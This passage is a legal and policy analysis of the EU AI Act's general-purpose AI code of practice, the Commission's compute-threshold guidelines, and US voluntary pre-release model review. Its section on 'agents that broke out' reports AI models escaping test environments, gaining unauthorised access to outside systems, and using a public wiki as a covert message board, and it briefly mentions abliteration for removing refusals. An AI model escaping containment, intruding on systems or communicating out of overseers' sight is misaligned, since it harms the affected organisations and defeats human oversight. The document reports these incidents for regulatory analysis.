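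The withdrawals also make the Commission's work much harder. An auditor could have checked whether Google met its fact-checking commitments, but now the Commission would have to prove that Google's other measures fail to reduce the risk. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research group that has long doubted the value of a voluntary code, adds that nobody has defined what success would look like. Platforms report how many posts they removed or labelled, but not whether disinformation reached fewer people. The group also noted in July 2026 that the code had not come up at the latest meeting of the board of national regulators. Other organisations still find the code worth joining. In *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*, Torrente (2026) announces that a French climate group has signed and calls the code the only way for many such organisations to deal with the platforms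 directly.

The GPAI code has a different legal basis. Companies made their promises on disinformation four years before the DSA existed, whereas experts drafted the GPAI code under Article 56 of the AI Act to explain duties already in that Act. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) claims that a "presumption of conformity" drove companies to join both codes, but neither code offers one, and the first platforms to sign the disinformation code had no such law to conform to. The AI Act also has no equivalent of the DSA's annual audit. The disinformation code deals with what people say and see online, much of it lawful, while the GPAI code's safety chapter deals with how developers test and secure their models.

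## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Article 56 of the AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, three months before companies had to meet the duties it would explain. Drafting began in July 2024, and the code was published on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, whereas the companies behind the EU's disinformation code had written that code themselves.

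The experts held 40 workshops and three rounds of consultation, which brought in more than 1,600 written submissions. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that over 1,000 stakeholders took part, while a Commission Q&A gives the number as over 1,400. The stakeholders included AI companies, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders.

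Two of the code's three chapters are for every company that offers a GPAI model. In the transparency chapter, companies promise to document each model and to share that information with firms that build products on it and, on request, with the AI Office. In the copyright chapter, they promise to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining.

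The safety and security chapter applies only to companies whose models pose systemic risk. A signatory identifies the risks of a model, analyses them through tests and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It also protects the model against theft, reports serious incidents, and sends the AI Office a report on the model before the model is released.

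The experts who wrote the Safety and Security chapter published a statement with it, which is included in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but thought it would succeed only if the Commission hired many more specialists. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the safety duties. They also worried that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow frontier developments.

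### From the Act to a forecast

The code is much more detailed than the Act. Article 55 requires a company to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", but it doesn't list the steps. In the code's first commitment, signatories promise to assess and mitigate these risks through a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. The measures under that commitment set out what the framework must contain.

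A signatory sorts each major risk into tiers and must forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may use forecasts made jointly with other companies. It must also explain its assumptions and how uncertain the forecast is.

If a company has signed the Code and its best model is in the second of four tiers for helping with cyberattacks, it must estimate when one of its models will reach the third tier and explain the estimate in writing. The company must confirm its Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the EU market. If it later changes the framework, it must add a version number and record what changed and why.

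Article 55 does not mention forecasts, tiers or version numbers. A company could probably assess its risks well without forecasting when those risks will grow, for example by testing its models more often. But a signatory has promised to make the forecast, and the AI Office can ask to see it.

### Who signed

Some 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025 (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). The European Commission's current list has 21 and includes no explanation for the difference, though signatories may withdraw at any time. Besides the large American companies and Mistral AI, the list includes many smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Pleias and Black Forest Labs. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on it.

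xAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign only the safety chapter, saying that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta did not sign any of the code, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act.

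xAI could reject the chapter on copyright, which affects how every company gathers its training data, and still accept the chapter on catastrophic risks. Meta objected to the relationship between the code and the law, so its objection applied to the whole code.

### What the Act allows companies and the Commission to do with the code

Article 53(4) covers all GPAI providers and Article 55(2) covers those whose models pose systemic risk. Both let a company rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A company that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission" (*Article 55, EU AI Act*). The code is legally temporary, but companies may organise their safety work around it for years before a standard replaces it.

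Article 56(6) of the AI Act originally allowed the Commission to give a code general validity by implementing act, a power also described in the recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Lawmakers removed this power in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They reasoned that codes have "limited legal effect" and so do not need formal approval. The Commission now only has to assess whether a code covers the duties in the Act, monitor whether it achieves its aims, and publish its assessment.

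The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Lawmakers thus removed the most direct way to make the code formally binding just as it began to matter most in practice.

Under paragraph 9 of the amended *Article 56*, the Commission may also write common rules itself if a code "cannot be finalised" by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds it inadequate. During the drafting, this gave companies a reason to cooperate, because without a code they might face binding rules they liked even less. The Commission and the board of member states have since judged the code adequate. Whether a finding of inadequacy now would revive the power is debatable, because the sentence granting it begins with the 2025 date.

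Under Article 93, the Commission can order a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that an order usually follows a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This could make a measure from the code legally binding on a single company. For instance, if the AI Office found Meta's testing inadequate, Meta could offer to test its models as the code describes, and the Commission could accept that commitment in a formal decision. Meta, which has not signed the code, would then have to follow that part of it.

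Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must consider commitments made under a code of practice when setting the amount. The article does not specify how much these commitments should affect the fine, or whether a company that signed a code and then broke its commitments should pay more.

### Why the code gives no presumption of conformity

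Academic writing on the Act often overstates the code's legal force. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that complying with the code gives "a presumption of conformity" with the corresponding requirements. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) makes the same claim about companies that sign and follow it.

Following a code of practice does not give a provider a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Article 55(2) attaches that presumption to harmonised standards, which appear in the sentence after the one on codes, and this may be why the two are confused. Lawmakers made the distinction explicit in recital 41 of the 2026 amendments, which notes that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Schwab and colleagues had already drawn it from the Act's original wording, and conclude that the code "cannot discharge a duty".

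The code does not give signatories a presumption of conformity. They can use it as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office may still ask whether their measures work. That evidence should carry considerable weight, since the Commission found the code adequate and would look inconsistent if it faulted a company for following it. But wrongly expecting a presumption may have practical consequences, because it gives companies more reason to sign than the law does.

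### How the Commission supervises the two groups

For signatories, the European Commission will concentrate on "monitoring their adherence to the code", according to its questions and answers on signing. It expects to trust signatories more because they are open about their measures. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this advantage for the duties in that chapter.

Companies that don't sign the code face the comparison with its measures and the additional requests for information described in the Commission's guidelines. According to the questions and answers, they may also receive more requests, at any time in a model's life, for access so that the AI Office can test it. The Commission explains that it will know less about how these companies work. This is fair, since an official would need more information about an unfamiliar safety system whatever the legal position. A company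 deciding whether to sign still has to consider the engineers' time that the extra tests would take.

Signatories also got a year of leniency. Until August 2026, if they had not yet carried out all their commitments, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and "not reproach them for violating the AI Act". Yet a company that falls short of a voluntary code has not necessarily violated the Act. The wording therefore suggests that officials expected to judge signatories' compliance with the Act largely by the code, though the Commission may only have meant to reassure companies about both falling short of the code and violating the Act.

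The signatories have formed a task force, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. Companies outside the code have no comparable forum for influencing how officials interpret the code. In a recital in the safety chapter, signatories agree to read the chapter in line with any guidance the AI Office issues on the Act, so the Office can change what it expects of them without amending the code.

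### The first requests for information

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines, including for misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The experts who drafted the safety chapter had wanted 100 in the safety team alone. The Commission has asked for 38 more people for the Office, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, told Soares that with so few staff the Office should concentrate on the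 handful of companies with the most capable models.

The Office can also draw on outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions a panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. The Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers too, which the drafters had recommended.

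The first formal requests went out on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives. The date of 29 August given in some accounts cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, includes confirmation from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

Virkkunen said that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. The code's safety chapter covers all these subjects, but the underlying duties come from the Act. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright because they had not published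 a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

These were "simple" requests. A company that ignores one can expect a second, and the Commission can fine it for ignoring that one too. Virkkunen said that not every provider had received a request, because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them for months. So a company's informal relations with the AI Office affected whether it got a formal request. The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is unknown whether signing the code also made a difference. Parrillo found a similar pattern among American companies, which followed guidance partly to stay on good terms with officials.

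### The agents that broke out

The hardest cases so far involve companies that signed the code. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

More incidents became public in September. On the 5th, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when it had arrived. Cornelißen cites press accounts that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks.

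The date matters because the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The code sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on severity (summarised in Jones Day, 2025). It is unclear whether messages on a wiki amount to a serious incident. If they do, an official deciding whether several weeks is too long will find the code's deadlines the obvious ones to use, and could easily apply them to a company that never signed the code.

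On 11 September Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. At that point the Commission had not opened a case against either company. The warning was a form of informal enforcement, and because it was public, customers who depend on a model in Europe could hear it as well as the model's developer.

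OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily given documents to the AI Office. In October the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The next month the Commission sent both companies further questions, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

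On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. As of 6 December the Commission had not announced any. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

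Signing has evidently not protected either company from scrutiny. It may have led the Commission to treat them more gently at first by letting them answer informally, though the Commission might have done the same for any cooperative company. The cases are weak evidence about the pressure to sign, because the incidents were serious enough to draw attention to any developer.

A legal obstacle could still stop the investigations. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both July incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the incidents fall outside the law. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because the risks a company must assess include those from the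 "development" of a model. Whether the Act applies may also depend on whether the models involved, or earlier versions of them, were already on the market.

The code is clearer on this point. Its signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including "development that occurs before and after" its release. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, OpenAI and Anthropic may have broken promises under the code without violating the Act, and the Commission could not fine them for that. It would have to rely on persuasion or on voluntary commitments from the companies.

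### A voluntary text read like a statute

In October 2026 the Commission published its study of Commitment 8, under which signatories promise to make clear who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. The code lists four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and checking that the arrangement works. It also asks companies to give the people with these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power.

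The European Commission study applies the standard methods for reading a statute and two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*. Under *effet utile*, judges prefer the interpretation that gives a provision more practical effect. The study then compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for companies and a detailed checklist.

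This is good evidence of hardening because it shows how officials expect companies to use the text. A company that only wanted ideas about risk management would not need to know how *effet utile* affects the interpretation of a subordinate clause. The checklist also adds detail. Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate risk, the code turns part of that requirement into four responsibilities, and the study turns those into items that a compliance officer can tick off. An AI Office official with little time might also tick off these items, much as FDA reviewers of generic drugs came to rely on checklists.

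The study may be reading the code closely only as a lawyer reads a contract, to establish what a company has promised. Signatories agree in the code itself that its commitments should be interpreted in light of their purpose, because AI develops so fast, and the study may simply be doing that. It is not a formal decision, and a company could follow a different reading of Commitment 8 without breaking any law. It would be stronger evidence that the checklist is binding in practice if the AI Office cited it when questioning a company, especially one that did not sign the code.

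Campaigners have also begun to speak of the code as law, although strictly the Commission can enforce only the Act. Uuk reports that in an open letter in November, The Future Society and other groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, called for both the Act and the code to be fully enforced. The signatories also point out that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

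### Does the code go beyond the Act?

Companies made this complaint well before the code was finished. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, a submission now in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to a draft requirement that companies describe how they screen their training data for harmful content and personal data. It argued that the Act requires them to describe only how they detect unsuitable sources. It proposed deleting or narrowing several such requirements.

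The Commission answers that the code creates no duties and explains only one of the ways to meet existing ones. In another recital of the safety chapter, signatories agree that alternative measures that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently deserve recognition and "consideration for wider adoption".

Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different things. The Act's wording does not require the forecast of future risk tiers or the four responsibilities in Commitment 8. But a law that requires companies to manage risk must leave the details to someone, and those details are not automatically extra duties, since a company that has to assess a risk needs some method of doing it. The complaint is strongest where a company could meet the Act's aim without the measure in question, and that has to be argued separately for each measure.

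Whether companies can in practice show compliance by routes other than the code depends on how the AI Office treats those that try. The code's extra detail already matters for signatories because the Commission monitors whether they follow it. Signatories can withdraw, but a company that did so now, in the first months of enforcement, would raise questions about which commitment it no longer wanted to keep.

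### What a company outside the code has to show

Meta, the best-known company that has not signed the code, has to work from the Act itself. If it offers a model with systemic risk, Article 55 requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, protect the model and its infrastructure from attack, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. For each duty, Meta has to describe what it does and explain why that is enough.

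A developer might decide not to forecast when its models will reach a new risk tier, and instead test each model at short intervals during training and stop training if the results cross a limit set in advance. In a comparison with the code, it would list the missing forecast and argue that frequent tests give earlier and more reliable warning. The AI Office could accept this, ask for the test results, or test the model itself.

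The Act does not define "adequate", so Meta cannot check beforehand whether its own approach would qualify. The Commission has approved the code as adequate and, as far as is known, has not published a decision on any company's alternative. Meta's lawyers therefore have one official example of an adequate approach and an incentive to stay close to it. This would change if the Commission published a few decisions accepting different methods, which would also help signatories that want to improve on the code.

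If Meta instead followed a harmonised standard that covered its duties, it would gain a presumption of conformity, which the code's signatories lack. Until then, the Commission only suggests the comparison with the code, and Meta may organise its explanation some other way. An official reading that explanation would probably still check it against the code.

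## The European Commission's guidelines on which AI models are covered

Before a company decides whether to sign the code of practice, it has to know whether the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI cover its model. The Commission published guidelines on this question on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties took effect. The guidelines interpret the Act's definitions, so they largely determine which companies have duties.

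### What the Act leaves open

The Act's articles set only one numerical threshold for classifying models. A GPAI model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and the total number used in training is called training compute.

On most other questions the Act gives only a general description, and the European Commission supplies the detail.

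| Question | In the Act | Added by the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a GPAI model? | "Significant generality" and a wide range of tasks | More than 10²³ FLOP, and able to generate language, or images or video from text |
| Does it pose systemic risk? | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Detailed rules on what to count |
| When does a company that modifies a model become its provider? | No test | When it uses more than a third of the original training compute |
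| Is the model on the EU market? | First supply in the course of a commercial activity | Some in-house use counts |
| Does the open-source exemption apply? | Free and open licence, public parameters | Which licence terms and ways of earning money rule it out |

The 10²³ figure has some basis in the Act's preamble, which suggests that models are general enough if they have at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and are trained on a large amount of data. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size and got results from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³. Its April 2025 draft had put the line at 10²², as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The Commission raised the line tenfold by changing its original sample, after deciding that several of the smaller models in it were unrepresentative because academics and nonprofits had trained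 them only for research.

The Commission calls the threshold of 10²³ FLOP of training compute an "indicative criterion" and allows exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can be one.

Even the Act's own 10²⁵ threshold depends partly on the guidelines, because they define which computation a developer should count. The Commission's general rule is to include all computation that contributed to the model's abilities. If a developer uses another model to write 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, it counts the computation used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety tests and failed experiments. Estimates only have to be accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer could in good faith report 8.5 × 10²⁴ for a model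 that is over the threshold.

### Two models on either side of the line

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to learn from it. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

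Suppose one developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Another trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Both models generate text and were trained using more than 10²³ floating-point operations, so both developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

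Only the larger model exceeds 10²⁵. Its developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate whether it will before the main training run starts, so they may have to notify the Commission before the model has been trained.

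The developer of the larger model can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, and the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. The developer can try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission expects the most advanced models to become more capable over time, so this should get easier to show for a model of any given size. Pointing to safeguards won't help, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing a risk that still exists.

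### Modifying someone else's model

Suppose a medical software company downloads the smaller model and fine-tunes it, or trains it further on its own data. With 10 billion tokens of medical text, this takes 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used in the original training. Under the one-third rule, the company does not become the provider of a new model. It would need to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to become one, and even then it would only have to document its own changes and deal with copyright for its own data.

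If the company fine-tuned the larger model instead, it would cross the threshold at about 6.7 trillion tokens. The Commission would then presume that the modified model poses systemic risk too, and the company would take on all the safety duties.

DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the company may not know how much compute the original developer used. If it can't estimate the amount either, it uses a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

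| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Presumed systemic risk | No | Yes |
| One-third line | 2.1 × 10²⁴ (5 trillion tokens) | 8 × 10²⁴ (6.7 trillion tokens) |
| Line if the original compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² (79 billion tokens) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ (2.8 trillion tokens) |

For the smaller model, the threshold is 63 times lower if the compute used for the original training is unknown. Companies that plan a lot of further training therefore have a reason to prefer models with a published size and training token count.

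A company could also bring the smaller model above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by training it on another 10 trillion tokens, which would add 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a total of 1.05 × 10²⁵. Under the Commission's counting rules, anyone who starts from existing parameters includes the compute used to produce them, so the modified model would probably count as posing systemic risk.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. But companies can change a model's behaviour a great deal with very little compute. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, describes retraining a model's values with 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is about 49 hours of work for a single chip and less than a hundredth of the lowest line in the table. This included a trial of abliteration, a technique for removing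 a model's tendency to refuse requests.

The Commission could have tested models' behaviour instead of measuring compute. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, one of six expert studies that the Commission's Joint Research Centre organised, considers both comparing a model's abilities before and after a change and using indirect measures such as compute. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) objects that both kinds of proposal measure how much a model has changed without first defining what the model is. A compute rule does, however, let a small company check whether it has exceeded the threshold without running many tests.

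### New versions, in-house models and open licences

The one-third rule applies only to companies other than the original developer. If the original developer keeps training its model, the Commission treats every version from the same large training run as one model, even if the developer sells it under a new name. In a later FAQ, the Commission says it chose this reading "for now" because it is hard to say how much change makes a new model.

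A developer may have until August 2027 to meet its duties for a model version released today if that version comes from the same training run as a model that was on the EU market before August 2025. Outsiders often can't check whether the two share a training run, because that may depend on unpublished details of the training.

The Commission also reads "placing on the market" to include some in-house use. A developer can place a model on the market without selling it or giving outsiders access if it uses the model for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or in a way that affects people's rights in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) connects this reading with OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident.

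OpenAI could argue that such a model was never on the market. The Commission could reply that OpenAI relied on it to provide its services, or that it came from the same training run as a model already on sale. Either reply would depend on facts about the model that OpenAI may not have published, and on the Commission's interpretation of the Act, which OpenAI could dispute in court.

Developers outside the EU can avoid becoming providers there by clearly excluding use of their model on the EU market. If another firm then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that firm as the model's provider.

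The open-source exemption frees developers from most of the documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so only the developer of the smaller model in the example could use it.

The Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly. A developer loses the exemption if its licence allows only research, or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. It also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there. It can restrict dangerous uses and keep the exemption, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users.

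### Why companies treat the numbers as law

The Commission states in the guidelines that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and that it will assess each case individually. A developer whose model used 2 × 10²³ FLOP can therefore argue that the model isn't general enough to count. But only the Commission enforces these duties, and it will follow its guidelines when it does. For an ordinary GPAI model, writing the documentation would usually be cheaper than arguing.

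A developer whose model falls just below a threshold in the guidelines wants to be able to rely on that threshold. EU courts generally hold the Commission to its own guidelines, so the developer has some protection if officials later change their minds about the model.

Lawyers and officials also describe the criteria more firmly than the phrase "indicative criterion" suggests. In *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, Bird & Bird tells clients that the criteria for a GPAI model together act as a "rebuttable presumption". One paragraph of the Commission's guidelines similarly refers to the threshold for a model "being presumed to be a general-purpose AI model". In its questions and answers, the Commission says that companies become providers "specifically when" a modification uses more than a third of the original compute, but the guidelines treat this only as an indication of a significant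 change.

Developers have begun to use the guidelines' method for estimating compute in their technical reports. *Thomson* multiplies the number of chips by their running time, speed and rate of use, as the guidelines suggest. It puts the larger Thomson model at about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP and concludes that the Act's stricter duties do not apply to it.

A model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can still pose systemic risk under the Act, which covers any GPAI model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced ones. But the Commission says in its frequently asked questions that developers below this threshold need not notify it or meet the safety duties unless it designates their model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP.

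### Is compute a good measure?

Lawmakers used training compute as a convenient way to identify the most capable models. In July 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) counted one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, that had officially been reported above 10²⁵ FLOP, and perhaps a handful of others. By April 2026, tens more were likely to exceed that threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier models doubles about every six months. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more models that are no longer exceptional.

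Measuring training compute can also miss capable models. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of training, and many models now "reason" at length before they answer, which uses compute each time someone uses the model rather than during training. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the rules it compared, including the AI Act, attaches any duty to this kind of compute.

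Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a similar problem. Suppose a company uses the 200-billion-parameter model from the example to write a trillion tokens of private training text, which takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on that text takes another 1.8 × 10²³. Under the guidelines, the company counts both amounts but not the 2.4 × 10²⁵ used to train the larger model. Its total is about 6 percent of the systemic-risk line, regardless of how much the smaller model has learned.

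Raising the compute threshold would spare developers of large but unremarkable models, but would do nothing about small, capable ones. Measuring capabilities directly could help with both, but *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the draft guidelines, pointed out that models quickly reach the top scores on benchmarks and that there is no standard way to run the benchmarks. The submission accepted compute "for now" but asked for an optional test based on capabilities. CERRE (2025), a think tank on regulation, criticised the compute thresholds for departing from the Act's original technology-neutral approach.

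The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable one at present. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a spokesperson says companies should find it fairly easy to check. Developers can also estimate compute before training, when there is no model to test. The Commission says it will keep looking for other criteria and may use benchmarks in future. Until then, it relies on exceptions for models that are misclassified by compute, which works only if someone tells it about those models.

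### How the numbers can change

The Commission can change the 10²³ figure and the one-third rule by amending its guidelines. It has promised to review the guidelines when experience, technology or a court ruling makes this necessary, but has not set a date. To change the 10²⁵ threshold, it must adopt a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states can block. The Act requires the Commission to change this threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and also lets it add benchmarks.

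In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states that September on updating the 10²⁵ threshold (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. An expert study for the Joint Research Centre, summarised in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), proposed regular reviews. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the same experts recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶. As of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, and the 10²⁵ threshold was still in force that September.

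As far as is known, the Commission has not revised the guidelines either. Mayer Brown (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake for 2025. The Commission has added to the guidelines through its frequently asked questions, which it can update at any time. There it has explained how to count synthetic data and suggested that in-house use may count as placing a model on the market in more situations than the guidelines list.

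Raising the systemic-risk threshold without changing the other numbers could make it easier to become a provider. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶, the larger model in the example would fall below it. For a company that fine-tuned that model without knowing its training compute, the limit would then drop from a third of 10²⁵ to a third of 10²³. The company could become a provider with a hundredth of the training compute previously needed, although with lighter duties. To avoid this, the Commission would have to revise the guidelines at the same time.

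## Voluntary pre-release review of frontier models in the United States

No federal statute requires an AI developer to show a new model to the US government before releasing it. Federal officials instead review frontier models through agreements and requests, which a developer can legally decline. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control power against two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide. Two weeks later OpenAI held back a new model at the White House's request.

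### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the government. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the Trump administration renamed the institute and seemed likely to steer it away from safety work, but that it kept testing models.

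On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. It also said it had renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the administration's priorities. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets evaluators see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block. Nothing in the announcements allows CAISI to delay a release.

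The day before, news outlets had reported that the White House was considering a clearance system for new models. Officials had become more worried in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Officials had argued for weeks over how restrictive and how mandatory the pre-release review programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Tom's Hardware reported that a May draft would have given the government 90 days with each model, but the final order reduced this to 30.

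The order requires the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, so, as Ropes & Gray (2026) points out, the decision belongs to an intelligence agency and not a civilian regulator. Because the test covers only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall below the threshold.

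Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified test with the EU's public criteria. A developer can estimate for itself whether a model's training compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but it has to ask the US government whether the same model is covered in the United States.

Officials also had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model in development was covered. It could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", and could help officials choose those partners. The partners would use their early access to protect critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids. Under the order, the 30 days end when the partners get the model, although some accounts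 say they end at public release. A developer that followed every step could therefore wait longer than 30 days before releasing the model publicly.

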